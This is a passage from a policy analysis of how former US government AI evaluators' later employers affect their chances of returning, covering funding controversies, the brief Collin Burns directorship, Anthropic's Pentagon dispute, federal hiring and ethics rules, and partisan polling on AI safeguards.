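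The total also includes gifts that had little to do with Anthropic. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made his donation in 2020, before Anthropic existed. Nearly all of it must have gone to groups other than Biden's campaign, which the Examiner named as the recipient, because federal law limits what one person can give a candidate directly to a few thousand dollars per election. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board after making his gifts. The Examiner counted only donations to Democrats, so its total leaves out any gifts Anthropic's investors made to Republicans.

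Moskovitz made his political donations separately from his foundation's grants, and federal tax law bars charities from supporting candidates. The people whose salaries those grants pay had no say in his politics. An observer can reasonably judge him by his donations, but they are weak evidence about a former evaluator at a nonprofit he helps to fund.

Wealthy people on the other side of the argument also spend heavily. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul*, 2026). Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, July 2026). These groups were formed to fight over AI policy, which does not divide neatly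 by party.

### A movement with critics on both sides

Effective altruism is not simply a Democratic cause, since many Democrats and others on the left don't defend it. Raji and Venkatasubramanian attacked it before Cruz did. AlgorithmWatch, a European civil society group, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks the attention paid to superintelligence weakens the response to AI systems already in use.

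Organizations that received Moskovitz's money also fight each other. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in 2022. In November 2026 the center attacked Anthropic, which Moskovitz had backed early on, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power." Its endorsers range from the climate activist Bill McKibben to Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to speed up. This conflict is evidence against treating AI safety, effective altruism and Anthropic as one bloc.

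Effective altruism may attract attacks because criticizing it carries little political risk. A Republican politician who criticizes the oil industry or evangelical churches will anger other Republicans, but no bloc in the party would defend effective altruism. The Republican offices that had used Horizon fellows did little to defend the program. Rounds' office did not answer Politico's questions, and Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking." Heinrich's office, on the Democratic side, said it benefited from the fellows' expertise. This is only mild support, since press offices have many reasons for staying quiet. But Rounds and Young did speak up for the AI Safety Institute in 2025, which suggests that some Republicans will defend AI safety work but not its donors.

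Mike Levine made a similar argument in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought opponents attacked the movement because they expected the attacks to help them win, and would do so even if effective altruists were not seeking power. If he is right, good conduct by the nonprofits will do little to stop the attacks. They might stop if the movement were a less useful target, for example because voters had never heard of it.

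A new name is unlikely to help much either. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, imagined a "head of AI security" making the same arguments in Congress as the old head of AI safety. He thought people would soon notice the resemblance and ask what the difference was. Open Philanthropy's new name, Coefficient Giving, has the same problem. The Examiner reported the change in an article about Moskovitz's money.

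### Compared with a think tank or an AI company

For an evaluator who wants to be acceptable to both parties, a nonprofit funded by effective altruists is probably a safer choice than a think tank openly tied to Democrats. Republican senators and the Heritage Foundation took on people from a program funded by Open Philanthropy, and they seem very unlikely to do the same with a Democratic policy shop. Many of those placements came before the harshest attacks, though, so the advantage may be shrinking.

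If she only wants to return under the next Democratic president, the think tank is the safer choice. Its party tie wouldn't hurt her, while a salary funded by effective altruists might draw objections from Democrats who agree with Raji or distrust anyone connected with an AI company. If she took the nonprofit job, she could face critics in both parties and have no strong defenders.

The risk of joining an AI company depends on the company, and it can change quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, partly because she could get along with the president's circle, and that Anthropic made no similar hire. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center. These gestures don't protect every company. OpenAI had hired one of Trump's advisers, but the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes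 the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026) still grouped it with Anthropic.

A job at Anthropic probably carries more political risk than one at an independent nonprofit with some effective-altruist money, while a job at a company on better terms with the White House probably carries less. But a company job also brings a financial conflict of interest, which worries people in both parties. A nonprofit employee with no shares would mostly avoid that conflict.

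Mixed funding seems to do little to satisfy hostile critics. RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government, but the Foundation for Freedom Online still used METR's link with RAND against METR, and treated government ties as part of the problem. Lucas (2026), in *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but 'Election Safeguards' Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, criticized three groups that advise Anthropic on elections. One was a center-right think tank with some left-leaning donors, and another had also received center-right grants. Both critics focused on the funding they disliked.

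A donor who funds only the left looks partisan, but donating to conservative groups as well can make the suspicion worse, because the donor can then look devious. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* presents effective-altruist support for Humans First, which campaigns for AI safety among conservatives, as evidence of a plot to "infiltrate the right."

All these examples come from writers who had already decided to criticize the funding. A Senate aide checking a former evaluator's background may be more open to persuasion, and mixed funding gives the evaluator a better answer. She can show that no single donor could force her employer to close, or that a contract with customers pays for her own work. Her answer is strongest if the nonprofit publishes its donors and doesn't spend their money on projects in which they have a financial interest. Mixed funding would help less if her whole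 salary came from one effective-altruist grant, even if her employer had dozens of other donors.

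## How a past employer speeds or blocks a government appointment

Suppose a former evaluator wants to return to the federal AI testing center. Somebody has to suggest her, political staff may check her loyalties, ethics officials will review her finances, and she and the department have to agree on a start date. Her last employer matters at every stage, and a job that gets her onto the shortlist can also prevent her from starting work.

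### From the shortlist to the first day

New administrations find many candidates for government jobs through people they already know. A presidential nominee's transition team starts collecting names before the election, and the departments continue the search after the inauguration. If a departing official joins a think tank full of former Biden officials, her colleagues can easily pass her name to a Democratic team, but a Republican team has little reason to call them. A job at a university or an AI company helps her less with Democrats, but Republicans might still come across her there.

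For a political job, the White House personnel office looks at a candidate's public statements, donations and past employers. Federal law forbids agencies from choosing career officials by party, so an evaluator applying for a career post should never face this check. The director's job is more open to political screening because the White House can object to the department's choice, even though the post needs no Senate vote.

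Passing the check gives officials little lasting security. In April 2025, Trump fired some National Security Council officials a day after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty in an Oval Office meeting (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025, *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns*).

Ethics officials ask an appointee what she owns and whom she has worked for. The basic rules are the same under both parties, although a president can ask appointees to make additional promises. Her start date then depends on her notice period, her security clearance and her pay. While she waits, more people in the government learn about her pending appointment, and any of them can object.

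### Collin Burns' four days

Collin Burns was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct the testing center. He held the post for four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's summary, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. But a Commerce Department official, who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. In this account, Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave the center, and a note at the end records the change.

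The two accounts disagree about whether Burns had really started, but they don't conflict over the reason, because the department gave none. An official could have made the same statement after the White House said to drop a candidate.

Later reports mostly favor the Post's version. ABC News carried the Associated Press story, which says the government hired and then fired the director within days. Transformer adds that the White House stepped in and that the decision was attributed partly to its antipathy toward Anthropic. But these outlets may be repeating the Post rather than independently confirming its account. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic.

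There may also have been a quarrel over who controlled the center. Goldman's *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026) reports that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. Around that time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to The Information, which dated the invitation to six months before its October report.

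The lack of warning and the Anthropic job most likely both counted. Officials who were about to share control of the center would have disliked any surprise appointment, but they are unlikely to have forced out a scientist from an uncontroversial laboratory in four days for that reason alone. The Commerce Department presumably knew where its candidate had worked, so the White House seems to have done its political vetting after the department made its choice.

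Working at an AI company did not generally rule people out. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts presents that as a problem. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), remained the center's head of AI safety. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that the White House had put Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on the president's science council in March. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the department had hired Christiano under Biden and keeping someone is easier than appointing them, while Zuckerberg's seat is advisory. Still, the objection to Burns seems to have been specific to Anthropic.

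Even a White House that liked Anthropic might have hesitated over Burns, because the director oversees tests of models made by Burns' former employer. Those tests became important within two months. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June, the company said in its defense that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong," according to Mitchell. If a recent Anthropic employee had been running the center, the company's critics could have dismissed that result, however carefully the staff had done the work.

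### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

Burns' removal also came less than two months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a security risk, which makes it hard to tell how much of the hostility toward him was partisan.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic let national security agencies use its model, Claude, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to a later court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

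The next day, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced on X that he would have the company labeled a supply chain risk. Neither post cited any legal authority, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Hegseth also announced that organizations doing business with the military could have no dealings with Anthropic, even outside defense contracts. That exceeded his department's powers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which also noted that no other AI company, including any Chinese one, had faced an equivalent sanction.

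The formal decision followed on March 3. The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters, each relying on a different law, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that one letter used the Pentagon's own procurement powers, and Anthropic challenged it in a federal district court in California. The other used a 2018 law on supply chain security, and challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

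The two courts have reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on March 26 and criticized the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic largely won that case in August on free speech grounds, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

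The Washington court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation, although it accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm while it waited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September the government argued that the California ruling did not affect this case because the two designations were "distinct agency actions," as quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court upheld the designation by a 2–1 vote on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

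On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. On November 20 Morse took that record as a sign that the court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

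When the White House turned against Burns in April, the government was fighting his former employer in two courts. In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested to the Washington judges that the main issue was trust and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile posture" in negotiations, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the government had just put a recent Anthropic researcher in charge of testing Anthropic's models, the company's lawyers could have questioned how much it distrusted the company. The White House might have dropped Burns for that reason even if it had no interest in anyone's party.

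Relations between the White House and Anthropic were improving that month, which complicates this explanation. On April 17, days before Burns lost the job, the two held a meeting that the White House called "productive and constructive," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The White House was also moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. Officials were apparently willing to use the company's products before they were willing to let one of its former employees direct the testing center. These positions are compatible, since dismissing a director would embarrass an agency more than dropping a model would.

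Earlier departures from government may still have hurt Burns indirectly. Goldman thought Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, might have contributed to its bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. If so, a Biden official's choice of employer in 2025 slightly reduced Burns's chances when he applied for a government job a year later. But the quarrel over military use would probably have been enough to stop him even if Anthropic had hired no one from the Biden administration.

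Burns was not a returning official, and none of the accounts links him to a party. His case is therefore evidence that an employer can block an appointment, but it provides very little evidence about what happens to people who leave government for an opposition-aligned organization. It does suggest that this White House would also be reluctant to appoint a former Biden official who now works at Anthropic, because she would have a party tie as well as the employer that was apparently the reason Burns lost the job.

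### Chris Fall's three months

Fall had the sort of record the White House wanted, and the department could announce him almost as soon as it dropped Burns. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, an uncontroversial nonprofit that operates research centers for the federal government.

Being acceptable to the White House did not give Fall much influence. He held technical meetings in June, during the dispute over Anthropic's models, but people closer to the president made the decisions. According to Transformer, his office seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and the results apparently had little effect on what happened. The administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments that month.

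On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The official also said that Arvind Raman, the new director of the center's parent agency, NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. If so, the search began before the resignation became public, which would fit either a temporary appointment or a permanent director who had privately given notice.

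Nobody has reported that Fall left because of his politics or his years at MITRE. His case shows at most that a trusted past helps someone get the job. Burns had worked for a company the White House distrusted and Fall had served under Trump before, but neither was director by the end of July.

Raman became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November. Raman had been dean of engineering at Purdue University before he came to NIST (*Arvind Raman Confirmed as the 18th NIST Director*, NIST, 2026), so a university career was no obstacle for this administration.

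Reuters reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. If the plan goes ahead, an evaluator who wants a senior post at the center will probably need White House approval from the beginning. She would then learn of any objection before giving up her old job, which at least makes a repeat of Burns' experience less likely.

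### Coming back under a friendly president

A Democratic administration could take office no earlier than January 2029. It would have thousands of posts to fill, and its staff would look first for people whose work they knew. Former officials have an advantage whatever they did after leaving government, because someone on the transition team has probably worked with them. They also know how the agency buys computing time, writes agreements with developers and handles classified results, so they could do useful work sooner.

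An intact team is even more valuable, because its members would not need to spend their first year learning how to work together. But the nonprofit that employed them might be reluctant to give them all up at once, because it would lose the people doing its work.

The department still needs a legal way to hire them. Political appointments are quick, but they are few, and appointees leave with the president. Career posts last longer, but an agency normally has to advertise them and let outsiders compete, which often takes three months or more.

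Under a rule called reinstatement, an agency may rehire a former career official without that competition if she held a permanent post in the competitive civil service. Her eligibility has no time limit if she completed three years of qualifying service or is a veteran with hiring preference. Otherwise it ordinarily ends three years after she left.

Many of the institute's early staff would lose their eligibility before a friendly president could take office in January 2029. An evaluator who joined in 2024 with no earlier federal service and left in March 2025, for example, would lose hers in March 2028. A colleague who stayed under Trump until the summer of 2026 would still be eligible in January 2029, as would a long-serving official like Elham Tabassi. So an evaluator who hopes to return as a career official may gain more from staying a little longer than from choosing the right employer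 afterward.

Borrowing an expert under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) avoids the deadline. Companies cannot lend staff this way, so an evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic would first have to spend at least 90 days at a university or an eligible nonprofit. Someone already at a university could start once the university and the agency had agreed on terms and she had any clearance she needed. These loans are limited to four years, about one presidential term, so they suit quick rehiring better than lasting restoration.

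Documented cases of a whole technical team reuniting after a change of party are hard to find. The closest is probably the White House's pandemic office, whose leader returned. Beth Cameron, a biologist by training, ran the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefense under Obama and left in early 2017. Trump's staff merged the directorate into another part of the council in 2018. By then Cameron was at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit whose biosecurity program received money from Open Philanthropy. In a March 2020 Washington Post piece, she criticized the closing of her old office. Biden reopened the directorate in January 2021 and put her back in charge.

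Neither the nonprofit job nor the public criticism kept Cameron from returning, and the criticism may even have reminded Democrats who she was. But her case makes returning to government look easier than it would be for AI evaluators. The country was in the middle of a pandemic, the president can choose his own White House staff, and Cameron owned no shares in a company whose products she would be judging.

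### The case against hiring from industry

Some of the strongest objections to reappointing a former official who joined an AI company would come from Democrats' own allies. The Revolving Door Project, the progressive group that counted former Biden officials in the industry, wants a future Democratic administration to keep them out of high-level jobs, especially in AI policy and procurement. It says welcoming them back to the "upper echelons" would be "a major fumble."

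The Project argues that when the companies hire former officials, they are paying for people who know how agencies make decisions and whom to call. OpenAI had a stake in such decisions. It faced lawsuits accusing it of designing a product that encourages suicide, and it wanted federal law to override state AI laws. It spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and paid outside firms another $660,000. If former officials return to government, the Project fears they will bring the company's view of the issues with them, even if nobody asks them for a favor.

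This objection has little to do with party. The Project also complains that Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association and hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump. An evaluator who had worked at Anthropic could therefore face opposition from Republicans because the company looks Democratic, and from progressives because it is an AI company that courts Republicans.

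The Project's argument is less persuasive for technical jobs. Few people have tested a frontier model before its release, and most of them learned to do it at a developer. If the center refused to hire any of them, it would have to train its own evaluators or depend on what the companies tell it. The Project's demand concerns senior posts, so it might not object to hiring someone from a developer as a technical evaluator, but it would presumably object to making her director.

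The Project and the Trump White House would probably both oppose appointing someone like Burns, but for different reasons. The White House apparently rejected him because of the particular AI company he came from, while the Project would object to his coming from any AI company. A Democratic administration could ignore the Project, which has no power to block appointments, but would have to expect it to publish the candidate's name and employer on the day of the announcement.

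### Shares, recusal and pay

Federal criminal law can also complicate a move from an AI company to a government job. An official may not work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances, or those of her spouse or minor child. If she owns part of an AI company, a test that could delay the release of its model might well affect her finances in this way. An exemption covers up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares that the matter affects, but not shares in a private company.

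She has three main ways to deal with the shares. She can sell them. She can ask the agency for a waiver, which is easier to get if her holding is small relative to her wealth. Or she can recuse herself from every matter that affects the company, which may leave an evaluator with little to do. Recusal can be broad; after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano agreed to stay out of all model evaluations at the testing center.

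Selling shares can leave an appointee with a large tax bill. If she holds $2 million of stock that cost her almost nothing, she would owe about $476,000 at the top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains, which is more than two years' salary for even a very senior civil servant. The government can prevent this by giving her a certificate of divestiture, which lets her postpone the tax if she puts the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. But she must be in office and have the certificate before she sells. If the company is private, she may also need its permission or have to wait for it to arrange a sale, and she would normally forfeit any unvested shares.

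For a year after leaving an employer, an official should generally stay out of matters in which that employer is a party, such as a contract or an agreement to test its models, if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. This applies even if she owns no shares in the company, though the agency can allow her to take part anyway. If the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning that the government was considering her, the restriction lasts two years. A large departure bonus from a lab could therefore keep her out of some of the center's work for longer.

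Biden went further for political appointees. The ethics pledge he introduced on his first day in office barred them for two years from matters involving their former employers and clients. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, but a Democratic successor would probably write a new one, perhaps with stricter terms for AI companies if groups like the Revolving Door Project get their way. Biden's pledge did not apply to career officials, so under a similar one, a director appointed by the president might have to keep away from her old lab's models for twice as long as the career evaluators who worked for her.

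Former Biden officials who signed the pledge can still return to government. Its post-employment promises covered lobbying and contacts with the government, not taking another federal job.

Pay can also be an obstacle. The main federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year, while a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times as much. An evaluator who took the company job because her government salary had stopped may now have a mortgage based on her higher income. University and nonprofit staff usually face a smaller pay cut, and on an IPA assignment they may be able to keep their existing salary.

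These legal and pay constraints make a job at an AI company a much bigger obstacle for a returning evaluator than the politics alone would suggest. A friendly administration can overlook her party ties, but it still has to follow a criminal statute and has limited power to raise her pay. A former official who works at a nonprofit and owns no shares might start within weeks, while a more experienced colleague at a lab is still waiting to sell her shares.

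The table compares the employers for an evaluator without an unusually strong record. The entries for a friendly administration are mostly predictions based on the hiring and ethics rules, because no Democratic administration has yet had the chance to rehire anyone from the testing center.

| Last employer | Under an unfriendly administration | Under a friendly administration |
|---|---|---|
| University | Probably the safest choice; Raman went from Purdue to running NIST under Trump | Can lend her under the IPA, and she seldom has shares to sell; the transition team may not think of her |
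| Nonprofit funded by effective altruists | Possible for a technical post, but critics may attack the donor | Can often keep a team together and may be able to lend her; some Democrats distrust the donor |
| Party-linked think tank | Very unlikely for a senior post; a career post should be open to her by law, but her résumé would attract suspicion | Best for getting her name to the transition team, and may be able to lend her |
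| AI company | Depends on the company; Anthropic apparently cost Burns the director's job, while Christiano stayed despite his past at OpenAI | Offers the most current testing experience; she may have to sell shares, avoid her old employer's models and take a large pay cut, and progressives may object |

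## Whether support for government AI safety work has split by party

In April 2026 the White House apparently had Collin Burns removed as director of the testing center because he had worked for Anthropic. But the administration still wanted AI models tested. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that on June 2 Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let the federal government review their models for security risks.

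"Support for government AI safety work" can mean support for safeguards on AI, for a government office that tests models, or for the people who have done the testing. A Republican who wants companies to prove that their models are safe may trust private auditors more than federal ones. Another may want a federal office but with entirely new staff. If the departures have made AI safety look partisan, support for the people should fall first, and support for the safeguards may never fall.

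### Voters in both parties want safeguards

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats are about equally worried about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting independents who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. In 2023, the year of Biden's executive order, the shares were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats, so the Republican politicians who attacked the order were not reflecting enthusiasm for AI among their voters.

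People who fear AI may still oppose safeguards because they also fear what a regulator would do with the technology. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters more directly about safeguards. The Star-Telegram reports that 64% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 63% of independents supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release.

The institute advocates stricter rules for AI, so it had a reason to choose a question that would draw support, and this one mentions no costs. It also ran the poll eight days after Trump's order, which may have reassured Republicans that reviewing models was acceptable. Still, the poll would have to overstate Republican support by more than 14 points for the true level to be below half.

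In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults that September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Republicans cannot have been very divided, because even if they made up 30% of the sample and included every opponent, 30% of them would have opposed the standards.

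The parties differ more over the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Trump had already spoken out against slowing down, and some Republicans may have taken their view from him. But most people in both parties thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control.

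### Confidence in regulators depends on who is president

Pew has also asked how much confidence people have in the government to regulate AI effectively and in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, February 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, February 2026 |
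|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Under Biden, Republicans were 16 points more skeptical of the government than Democrats were, but a year into Trump's term, Democrats were 13 points more skeptical than Republicans. People were probably judging the president who would do the regulating.

The reversal seems to have happened fast. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Anderson and Bishop report. (This survey worded the question differently, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.) Democrats trusted the European Union more than their own country, by 54% to 36%, so they evidently still had faith in regulation but had lost faith in the people who would carry it out in Washington.

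A testing office can therefore gain or lose a great deal of public confidence without changing its staff or methods. A Republican who distrusted the office in 2024 may really have distrusted Biden, and that distrust could disappear as soon as a new president took over. But most Republicans remained skeptical even with Trump in charge, so party loyalty explains the change in their trust better than its overall level.

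Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. About four in ten adults trust neither party on AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats think their own party would handle it better. But Democrats may be gaining an advantage. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a national poll five weeks before the midterms, found that independents sided with Democrats on several issues, including AI, and that 71% of all respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. If Democrats campaign on stricter guardrails, safeguards could come to look Democratic for reasons unrelated to former officials.

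### What state legislators thought in 2021

Legislators decide whether a testing office gets money and staff. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked state legislators about AI before either party had a settled position on it. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators in the country in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Only 129, about 2%, took part. The respondents came from 44 states, and 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

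Of the legislators surveyed, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between stressing AI's benefits for innovation and treating its social and ethical risks as a major concern, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the risks. Similar shares of both parties supported requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

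Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what government should do. Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, while 53% of Republicans preferred less formal oversight and another 8% wanted industry to regulate itself.

The 31-point gap is the most relevant figure for a testing center, but it is imprecise. The sample included only about 84 Republicans and 43 Democrats, so the true gap could be roughly 13 to 49 points. Respondents may also have been unusually interested in AI. But even a 13-point gap would mean that, two years before the AI Safety Institute existed, Republicans who shared Democrats' worries were less willing to hire government experts to address them.

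Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics somewhat higher in general, but the difference disappeared on specific questions. Both parties put academics second on average for ethical and social issues and third for security and economic competitiveness.

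This is encouraging for an evaluator who goes to a university and answers narrow technical questions from there. But it doesn't show that a university is a better choice than a think tank, because the survey grouped academic researchers with think tanks.

### Two votes in Colorado

The same study traced how four AI rules became law in three states, and Colorado provides the closest comparison. In 2021 its legislature passed a bill on discrimination by AI systems that set insurance prices, on a party-line vote. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified for the bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for large exemptions. No academics testified.

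A year later the same legislature considered a fairly strict bill on facial recognition, which stopped police and public schools from acquiring the technology while a working group wrote a policy. Six academics gave evidence, more than any other kind of witness, and all supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill. It passed with votes from some Republicans, including some who had argued against the insurance bill.

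Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped, but the bills differed in other ways that could explain the votes. Insurers are experienced lobbyists with a lot of money at stake, while the facial recognition companies had few allies, and even a police chiefs' association wanted a pause. Republicans may also find it easier to restrict government use of AI than business use. And the academics may have taken part partly because the subject was already less partisan.

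In the other two states, the wording of the problem mattered. Idaho's Republican legislature considered a 2019 bill on software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the part that opened the software to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. Illinois's 2019 law, which made employers tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, had support from both parties, but in 2021 some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

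These cases fit Dean Ball's account of how the AI Safety Institute became polarizing. They suggest that Republicans are more likely to support an office that tests whether a model can help build a weapon than one that also studies discrimination.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement between the parties may be shallower than it looks. Some Republicans may accept a light rule to prevent a stricter one, while Democrats accept it as a first step toward the stricter one. Voluntary model testing could easily be a compromise of this kind. The study is also a limited guide to Congress in 2026 because it covers only a few state laws that passed and no bills that failed.

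### Republicans who want more testing

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed new federal rules. In September 2026, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival, Trump called the idea a "hoax." Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

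Other Republicans disagreed in public. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax," although he too wanted industry to take the lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an AI bill with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Senator Josh Hawley and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill for a federal testing program. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter to congressional leaders, in which they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, appeared at the same event on AI.

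Some Republicans distrust Congress as well as technology companies. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who is leaving office, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as concluding that a president and cabinet secretaries would have to fix the problem. That argument supports a federal testing office, but it would count against an evaluator who returned from an AI company.

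Outside groups on both the left and the right have also pressed for AI safety rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter's signers include the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The administration has moved toward voluntary testing. Trump's June order asked developers to submit their models but did not require them to. In late September he announced an agreement in which AI executives promised to accept third-party safety assessments and tighten their internal controls, and the government wrote no new rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Hawley told reporters he was glad the administration was doing some informal testing but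 wanted to "put a little more process around it."

With this shift, Trump seems to have accepted model testing but to want people he trusts to control it. He did not return to Biden's approach, and the shift did little for the testing center, which has stopped publishing its assessments and may lose senior officials to the White House. A Democrat could want the same tests to continue under different people.

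### Bills with sponsors from both parties

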